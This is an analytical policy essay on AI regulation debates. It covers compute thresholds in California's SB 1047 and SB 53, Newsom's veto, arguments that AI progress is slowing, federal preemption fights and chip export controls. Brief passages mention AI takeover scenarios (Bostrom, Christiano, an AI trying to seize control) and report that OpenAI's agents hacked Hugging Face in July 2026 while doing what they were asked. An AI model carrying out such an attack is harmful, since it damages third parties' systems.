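The bill's final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

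Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

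Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, using an optimistic rental price for chips. On that estimate, the bill's $100 million cost condition would have exempted models that barely crossed the compute line, and the bill would have started to apply at around 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Operations per dollar were also doubling about every two years, so $100 million would have bought nearly twice as much training by 2026.

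The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that a model covered by SB 1047 would take roughly ten times the computing power of any model that existed at the time. The campaign for the bill wrote on its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that such models would be "substantially more powerful" than existing ones. That claim assumes that capability increases with compute, which the critics dispute.

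The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1, and the legislature passed the final version "overwhelmingly", according to Michigan Public (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Why critics call the lines obsolete

Heim and Koessler describe the reasoning behind a threshold as a chain in which more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. The chain could break if larger training runs yield less than they used to, which is a slowdown claim. It could also break if developers get their gains from post-training or longer reasoning, or learn to get the same capability from less compute.

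If returns to compute are falling, a compute threshold will cover large models that are harmless, but if developers are getting more out of each operation, it will miss small models that are dangerous.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the efficiency argument in April 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argued that companies already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to. His example was a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He thought legislators had no good option. A fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry, while one that rose with the frontier would cover only the largest companies and miss smaller ones that reached the same capability with less compute.

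Ball is right that a compute threshold cannot contain a capability for long. But a threshold can still be useful if it covers the first models to acquire a dangerous capability, and those will probably come from the companies that spend the most. Ball himself was willing to keep reporting requirements for frontier models.

Andreessen Horowitz made a different case. In an article from May 2025, Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that thresholds on compute and training cost would burden startups. Guido Appenzeller is an investor at the firm and Matt Perault runs its AI policy. They returned to the subject in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation they recorded after California passed SB 53 that September. (a16z is the firm's nickname.)

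Appenzeller called any number in a law "just a time bomb", because chips keep getting faster and a hobbyist will one day be able to exceed it at home. He said that the leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than its counterpart ten years earlier. At that speed, one H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If chips improve a thousandfold again, a single chip could do it in under a year by about 2035. That gives a legislature about ten years to change the number, which is plenty of time. The problem looked nearer in the conversation because the EU's threshold was given as about 10²³, a hundred times too low. SB 1047 had also dealt with this objection by requiring that a model cost more than $100 million to train, which would exclude hobbyists.

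Their point about shared models is better. Many startups fine-tune a free model that another company trained. It is unclear whether such a startup should count only its own training operations or also the original developer's, which it may be unable to find out. If the law counts both, a startup with seven employees could cross a threshold meant for companies the size of Google.

Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold, because a company with large revenues can afford lawyers. They wrote that a Texas proposal to set the threshold at $100 billion would probably still separate startups from large providers. That threshold would also have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenues in 2025 were far smaller. Revenue is a good measure of who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and a company can train a very powerful model before it sells anything.

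Appenzeller doubts that a model's size and its danger are related at all, and his colleague Casado has called them uncorrelated. Appenzeller also thought that the models of 2025 were "light years" from acting on their own. But the case he and Perault made against thresholds depends mostly on chips improving quickly, and it does not require AI progress to be slow.

### The dispute among researchers

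*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the strongest technical case against the thresholds. Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, bases part of her argument on a slowdown, writing that returns to additional compute are diminishing. But most of her evidence shows small models improving quickly. The best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 percent to 77 percent. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

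These comparisons use parameter counts, but the thresholds are set in operations, which also depend on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Falcon still took about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B, so Hooker's example supports her point less strongly than it first appears. Both models also used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

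Hooker's argument about where the thresholds are set is more convincing. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and she thinks none could, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. At least one model soon used six times that much compute without seeming notably more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that changes with each year's models, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

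Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Tests of a model's capabilities should then determine what precautions its developer must take. The EU already takes this approach with online platforms. A platform that reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses, but it is not presumed to be harmful. Under this approach, a government should attach only light duties to a crude measure and needs better evidence to impose burdensome ones.

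This answers much of Hooker's critique, but Heim and Koessler's defence also has weaknesses. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. But they also reported that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ while remaining well below SB 1047's threshold. Four months before OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1, they conceded that compute would become a worse guide if pre-training came to matter less, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

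Reasoning models are a problem for compute thresholds because they use much of their compute to answer questions, which is called inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that enough inference could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, but a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more inference. Counting inference would be awkward, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold laws attached any duty to inference.

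*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also cites distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar capabilities with much less compute. A regulator would have some warning, because the large model has to exist first and may already have crossed the threshold.

Despite these problems, nobody has found another measure that regulators can apply as easily in advance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this as the main reason for using compute thresholds in law. The thresholds are still a fairly good way to find the companies at the frontier, since the leading models come from developers with enormous amounts of computing power, but they are a bad way to judge how dangerous a particular model is. They also get worse at this each year as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

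### What Newsom's veto message says

Newsom's veto is the best-known decision against a compute threshold, and he made it without claiming that AI was slowing. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace". He called AI a "fast-moving technology" and said any effective framework had to keep up with it.

His main objection was that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky.

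Two phrases in Newsom's message could be mistaken for claims of a slowdown if quoted alone. He described AI as "still in its infancy", which refers to its age, not how fast it is growing. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities, meaning evidence of where they were heading. The press reports about disappointing new models did not appear until six weeks after the message.

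JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Newsom viewed the bill as premature. Lofgren had used that word, but it does not appear in Newsom's veto message. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) was more accurate and focused on the bill's neglect of smaller systems.

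Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't publish, since much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. But there is no evidence that he thought AI was slowing, and citing the veto to support a slowdown claim reverses his published reasoning.

His objection would be a good reason for a broader law, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied the next month that without a compute filter, every startup would have to put every new model through expensive safety tests. It proposed testing only models above a compute threshold and restricting only those that proved dangerous. Its example was a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount that people expected GPT-5 to need. Choosing the exact number is hard. OpenAI did not make another hundredfold jump in compute for GPT-5, so a threshold just below the expected figure would have missed it. Transformer did anticipate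 part of this problem, suggesting that laws could also count compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

### What happens to a threshold if models stall

People who favour high thresholds have a quick reply to anyone who predicts a plateau. If models stop improving, they say, none will reach the line, so the rule will bind nobody and cost nothing. The reply assumes that developers stop spending more on training when capability stops rising. Those two things can come apart:

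| | Dangerous capability keeps rising | Dangerous capability stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending on training keeps rising** | More models cross the line and they are more dangerous, so the rule does its job | More models cross the line but the danger does not grow, so the rule costs money and prevents little |
| **Spending on training stops rising** | Few new models cross the line while danger grows below it, so the rule is cheap but misses its target | Few new models cross the line, so the rule costs little |

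The reply fails if companies spend more on training without making models more dangerous. Suppose that larger training runs had stopped producing better models in 2024, but companies had kept scaling up because they had already ordered the chips or were hoping for a breakthrough. The largest models at the time had used about a tenth of SB 1047's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, models would have crossed the threshold in about 20 months without becoming any more dangerous.

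The Assembly committee wrote that models trained with 10²⁶ operations "may end up being completely harmless" and that testing them might make no sense in five years, when models a thousand times larger could exist. The bill therefore let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, although only the legislature could change the $100 million condition.

The cost of this failure would probably be modest. A harmless model would pass its tests, so the ban on dangerous releases would not affect it, but the developer would still have to pay for the tests, audits and paperwork. A company that spends more than $100 million on one training run can afford that, and without the tests it would be hard to know that the danger had stopped growing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register large models has practically no downside even if compute is a poor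 guide to risk, but accepts that rules against deploying certain models need a careful comparison of costs and benefits.

Investors would also stop paying for bigger models that were no better, so the leading companies would not stay in this position for long, but companies further behind might. As chips get cheaper, a startup can afford to train a model that is above the threshold but much weaker than models people have used safely for years. This can happen even if the best models are improving quickly, and it is the most reasonable part of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint.

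If spending and capability both stop rising, the reply is mostly right. After seven years, though, cheaper chips would still let developers do about ten times as much training for the same money. SB 1047's cost condition would have excluded those models, but a threshold based on compute alone would not. The reply also holds only if the stall comes before models reach the threshold. That was possible in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations.

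If capability rises while spending stays flat, the rule does impose almost no burden, but it also protects almost nobody. Newsom worried about this false sense of security. At the end of 2026, spending and capability are both rising. But METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a compute threshold would miss some of the progress.

### What SB 53 kept and changed

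Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly one year after the veto. Wiener had expanded the bill in July 2025 on the advice of experts whom Newsom had convened, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total but not inference, so it covers only some of the newer sources of progress.

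SB 53 dropped the $100 million condition on training costs and added a revenue threshold. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

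The law has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A crude filter like a compute threshold suits these lighter duties better than it suited SB 1047's, because a mistake about which models to cover now burdens developers less.

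Perault and Appenzeller welcomed the idea of a revenue threshold but worried about a company that had reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with only tens of employees, which they said SB 53 would treat like Google. The law would do so only if the company had also trained a model above the compute threshold. The law also seems to answer their question about shared models, since it applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

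The revenue threshold misses companies with a lot of funding but little revenue. Sutskever's company had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a frontier model, it would have to publish basic information about the model on release, but it would not need a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 does not fix the problem Newsom gave as his main reason for the veto. The legislature acknowledged in the text that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be necessary. Like the veto message, the law is based on the assumption that AI is moving quickly, and it describes the frontier as "rapidly evolving". It calls for a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

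New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Some of the pressure now is for stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI called for amendments that would expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

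## The argument that without a takeoff there is little to regulate

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while insisting that AI was advancing quickly. Some opponents of regulation in Washington have argued instead that a takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, is not happening. They reason that if no takeoff is coming, the most alarming warnings are wrong and much of the case for special AI rules fails. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the best-known version of this argument against the warnings in August 2025. An essay in City Journal argued that safety rules are therefore a mistake.

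### Sacks's post

Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On Saturday 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Its central argument runs as follows:

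1. The warnings assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.
2. If that were happening, no competitor could overtake the leader.
3. In fact the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, and companies keep overtaking each other with new versions.
4. The warnings were therefore wrong.

Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". He said five American companies were competing hard, and open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. People still had to set the goals, write the prompts and check the output, so he thought predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

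He also qualified the argument more than his critics usually mention. He said he was not denying progress, and he saw strong improvement in quality, usability and price. He warned that the race could change quickly and that a few companies might dominate once the investment boom ended. In the post, he denied a takeoff and, in passing, dismissed AGI, but he did not claim that AI was slowing down.

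The post does not mention regulation either. Sacks thought the most likely danger was an alliance of corporate and state power, in which companies' safety teams would serve as government censors, and he saw competition as the protection against it. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published the following week in the newsletter Transformer, predicted that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown and that preparing for very powerful AI would seem less urgent.

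Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, went further than Sacks. He wrote on X after the launch that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

Cowen endorsed Sacks's post. He was pleased with GPT-5 as a product but thought it counted against the extreme scenarios for AI, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to Sacks unconvincing.

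### What clustering shows about the pace

Sacks was right that companies overtaking one another is hard to reconcile with a takeoff at one of them. If the leader's models were making its own research much faster, its lead should grow. The close competition of August 2025 is decent evidence that this had not yet happened, but very weak evidence of how fast the whole group was advancing.

Suppose five companies each release a model every five months, staggered so that one comes out each month, and that the best available model doubles in capability every four months. Each release then beats the previous one by about 19 percent. The best model improves eightfold in a year, even though no company leads for more than a month and the newest of the five models is only twice as capable as the oldest.

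If the doubling time were two years, the newest model would be only 12 percent ahead of the oldest. So models are slightly more likely to be tightly clustered when progress is slow. But companies also stay close because they buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and read the same research. Benchmarks make the models look closer than they are, because scores bunch together at the top once every good model can answer nearly all the questions.

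Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* pointed out that many people judged GPT-5 against its recent rivals instead of against GPT-4. Dean Ball, who left the White House that month, looked at a longer period. He thought AI had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were fooling themselves.

A takeoff could also happen at several companies at once, if they all learn to automate their research at about the same time. In 2026, METR found that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence that AI was speeding up AI research while the market still had several strong competitors.

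### Whether the warnings needed a single leader

Some arguments about the risks of AI did depend on a fast takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how one project might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in such a takeoff. Evidence of close competition should make people less worried about that scenario. But Bostrom also wrote a chapter on futures with many competing AI systems. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further and described how people could gradually lose control of an economy run by many AI systems, without a sudden takeoff by any one of them.

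The dangers that SB 1047 addressed don't depend on one company being ahead of the rest. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model, and competing companies produce several. If each of five companies has a 2 percent chance per year of having its model stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is almost 10 percent. Sacks also welcomed open-source models, which a terrorist could download without stealing them.

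Close competition may also make companies less careful. In the example above, a company that spent an extra month on safety tests would lose its entire turn in the lead.

Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many people working with AI, with no single dominant system. Such a balance would help if one AI tried to seize control, because the others could resist it. It would help much less against harms that are easier to cause than to prevent, such as a pandemic.

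Sacks's point that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is also weaker than it looks, because an AI system can do serious damage while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun said they had done exactly what they were asked to do.

### Judging a forecast two years early

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Sacks wrote his post more than two years before that date. The scenario had coding agents rapidly taking over in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario. Someone who believed *AI 2027* would not have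 expected a takeoff by August 2025, so the absence of one was not evidence against the scenario.

Vaguer forecasts become slightly less credible with each month that passes without a takeoff. Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gave a 50 percent chance of a takeoff by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the six years. After seven months without one, they should lower the figure to about 47 percent. GPT-5 might justify a somewhat larger change, since people had expected more of it, but it does not come close to refuting the forecast.

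A forecast can also fail before its end date if its intermediate steps turn out to be wrong. *AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about coding agents. According to a later essay in City Journal, some technology commentators on X came to agree in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after updates made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, much more reliable. These commentators were enthusiasts, and many people would reject their definition of AGI, but they reached this view only about four months after Krishnan had called imminent AGI effectively disproven.

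Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thought his view reasonable if he meant within six months or a year. But the launch of GPT-5 could not rule out AGI over a longer period. Even Gary Marcus, who thought the launch vindicated his doubts about scaling, said at the time that AGI might be 8 to 15 years away. A government should already be preparing for AGI on that timescale.

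Mowshowitz was more worried about the political effects. In *GPT-5*, in the newsletter thezvi, he warned that a badly handled launch was giving Washington a false impression of AI progress. An acquaintance who worked on AI policy said that people who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was "a failure". But he doubted that the launch had changed the administration's policy. He saw GPT-5 as only "the latest talking point", because Sacks had for months been defining the AI race as a contest for market share.

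He was right that Sacks already favoured the policy he used GPT-5 to defend. That is a good reason to check Sacks's argument, but it doesn't show that Sacks disbelieved it. Sacks had also given up some obvious financial interests. His investment firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the administration, according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

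### Chau's essay in City Journal

Brian Chau, who wrote the City Journal essay that calls regulation the greater risk, ran Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigned against AI regulation. The essay is a response to *AI 2027*. It probably dates from the spring or early summer of 2025, because it calls *AI 2027* the safety movement's "latest" project and does not mention GPT-5. Chau told subscribers to his newsletter, From the New World, that he had thought *AI 2027* deserved mocking tweets more than a formal rebuttal, but wanted to teach more people about S-curves.

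Chau argues that every major research field eventually meets diminishing returns and that AI is now reaching that stage. Because complying with regulation is expensive, he concludes that legislators who write rules for a takeoff are imposing high costs to prevent something that will not happen. He says that AI has not hit a wall and is only "gradually slowing down".

The first step is well supported, but the second does not follow from it. Chau gives computer processors as an example of a field with diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the industry hired those researchers, and the number of transistors kept doubling for decades. Research can get much harder without progress slowing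 if the effort put into it grows enough. Investment in AI was growing very quickly when Chau wrote, and AI has since started to do some of the research.

To explain why progress should slow, Chau quotes the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, the computing power that a task requires follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

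S = Φ((ln C − μ)/σ),

where C is the available computing power, μ and σ are the mean and spread of the bell curve, and Φ gives the share of the curve to the left of a point. If C grows exponentially, ln C grows by the same amount each year, so AI moves along the bell curve at a steady speed.

If AI's ability in Hanson's model rises by half a standard deviation a year, starting where AI can do 2 percent of tasks, the share rises to 7 percent after one year, then to 16, 31 and 50 percent. The annual gains grow until AI can do half of all tasks, then shrink. So if the model is right and progress is already slowing, AI can already do most of the tasks in question, which would not justify calling its development "mundane", as Chau does. If AI is still at an early stage, progress should speed up under the same model.

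Chau writes that "preliminary evidence" suggests AI has passed the turning point, but he does not describe that evidence. Measurements since then mostly suggest the opposite, at least in programming and mathematics.

### Where the essay's cost figures come from

Chau writes that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, and attributes the estimate to Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The two figures are for separate Californian rules, both still drafts at the time, and neither is a total for existing regulation. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) gives $4 billion as the low estimate of what a rule on assessing privacy risks would cost over ten years, and $177 billion as a high estimate for a rule on automated decisions. Rinehart got the $177 billion figure by asking xAI's chatbot,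 Grok, to play a compliance officer and estimate how many hours the work would take. Using California's official assumptions, he got a high estimate of $28 billion for the same rule.

Rinehart's ten-year totals also seem to be at least nine times too high. California's economists estimated that the rule on privacy risks would cost businesses $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. The ten-year total is therefore $486 million to $765 million, but Rinehart reports $4 billion to $7 billion. Assuming that businesses pay the full ten-year total in each of the ten years, then applying his 2 percent discount rate, gives almost exactly his range. The same mistake reproduces his figures for the rule on automated decisions, and the $177 billion probably contains it too. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, who opposes California's rule on algorithms,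 gives a projected cost of just over half a billion dollars.

The essay also says that a single regulation may take a business 1,140 hours. That figure came from another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, and was for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed under Biden's executive order. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours and Grok's was 380, while the official figure works out at 333. The department expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies. Even if all 15 had needed 1,140 hours of work at the $101 an hour that Rinehart quotes for lawyers, the total would have been about $1.7 million a year. Chau instead imagines dozens of such rules applying to tens of thousands of companies. By the time the essay appeared, Trump had already rescinded the order behind the proposal.

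Rinehart was more cautious than Chau. He called all the estimates "heroic" and said that the costs might turn out to be justified.

The figures would not support Chau's conclusion even if they were correct. The expensive rules protect people from misuse of their data and from unfair automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and those benefits do not depend on whether AI takes off. The rule that did depend on expectations about frontier models was cheap. A slowdown would weaken the case for rules like it, but dropping them would save very little money.

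### The fight over state laws

The largest attempt to stop AI regulation in the United States began before GPT-5 came out. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In thezvi's *AI #123*, Mowshowitz set out to explain why the vote was so lopsided.

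A ten-year moratorium makes most sense if AI will not change much in ten years, or if Congress can be relied on to act in the meantime. Opponents questioned the first assumption. Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June that AI was advancing much too fast for such a blunt measure. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

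Supporters relied mainly on two other arguments. One was that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very hard, although he was predicting rapid progress. Crenshaw makes the same argument on behalf of small businesses, 65 percent of which told the Chamber they were worried about the cost of conflicting laws.

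The other argument was competition with China. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) combines the two, arguing that Chinese companies benefit from one national set of rules while American startups waste engineers' time on contradictory ones. Some witness in Congress may well have said that AI was slowing down, but the case for preemption did not depend on that claim. The argument about China is stronger if AI is advancing quickly, because the winner of the race gains more.

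The patchwork argument supports a single federal law, whether strict or light. Fortune concedes that China's national rules are hardly light. When Ball left the White House, he similarly said that preemption should not look like a moratorium, and that it would be "insane" to give companies preemption and protection from lawsuits in return for publishing a few documents. He wanted preemption and also thought AI was advancing fast, so the two views are compatible.

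Republicans in Congress tried again on 20 November 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) describes. That attempt also failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration found too burdensome. By March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, his plan for preemption also included measures on child safety and electricity prices, two sources of public anger that had nothing to do with a takeoff.

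### The White House and the September appeal

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, called for slower AI development and more government oversight. Trump rejected the idea immediately. In Ireland on 13 September, he complained of people "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*. The next day he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

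Trump's claim was about danger, and he did not base it on AI being slow or weak. AI must be very powerful if whoever wins it wins everything. By November he had softened his tone a little, telling reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of "robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

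Sacks, who had stopped being Trump's AI adviser in March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he refused them an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and a government approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. He also questioned METR's independence.

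Sacks consistently defended competition. In 2025 he said it would protect the public from concentrated power, and in 2026 he opposed an agreement to restrain it. But his earlier description of the market undermines his advice to slow down voluntarily. If companies keep overtaking each other, one that stops will soon lose its lead while the others carry on. In the example of five companies taking turns, a pause by one would delay the best available model by about a month. A longer delay would require the companies to stop together, but competitors that agree to restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law.

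Liability is a better answer, because it applies however fast AI improves, and companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to be careful. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. But liability works badly for the largest disasters. Compensation cannot help people who have been killed, and a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so it has too little incentive to prevent that damage.

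House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's point that the companies did not need Congress to slow down. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against hurrying into rules that Congress did not yet understand. His warning is a version of the old argument that early rules miss their target, which does not depend on a forecast of slow progress. Johnson proposed a summit with Trump and the companies.

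Democrats wanted to act urgently but disagreed about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, while Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee. Some Republicans also broke with the White House. Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that development must slow down. The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a narrower bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Basu thought any broader agreement was almost unimaginable in 2026, and that Trump could veto it anyway.

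Senator Rick Scott of Florida doubted that Congress would act, since it had not passed a budget. By late October, some of the irritation was with the AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described their leaders as a "monumental political liability".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried again at the start of December, when all three asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei had set out a detailed plan in November, which included a pause before each new model could help build the next. Sacks called it regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the Axios column. LeCun had made the same accusation against supporters of regulation in 2023. Whether the accusation is fair depends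 on which companies the rules would burden most, not on whether AI keeps improving.

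## The argument that a plateau makes chip export controls unnecessary

Sacks described a market in which no company could get far ahead of the others. If the same is true of countries, one of the main reasons for keeping advanced AI chips from China is weaker. Many supporters of export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad) defend them as a way to reach superintelligence before China does. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task. Opponents reply that if AI has reached a plateau, there is no such race to win, and the controls mostly cost American companies sales.

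### From the H20 to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted exports of the machines that make them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20.

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025. Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised licences, and the Commerce Department began issuing them in August. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

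In December 2025, Trump made a much bigger concession. He announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 performs more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. A rule in January 2026 let officials consider each application separately, capped exports to China at half the amount sold to American customers, and required sellers to check that the chips were not for military use.

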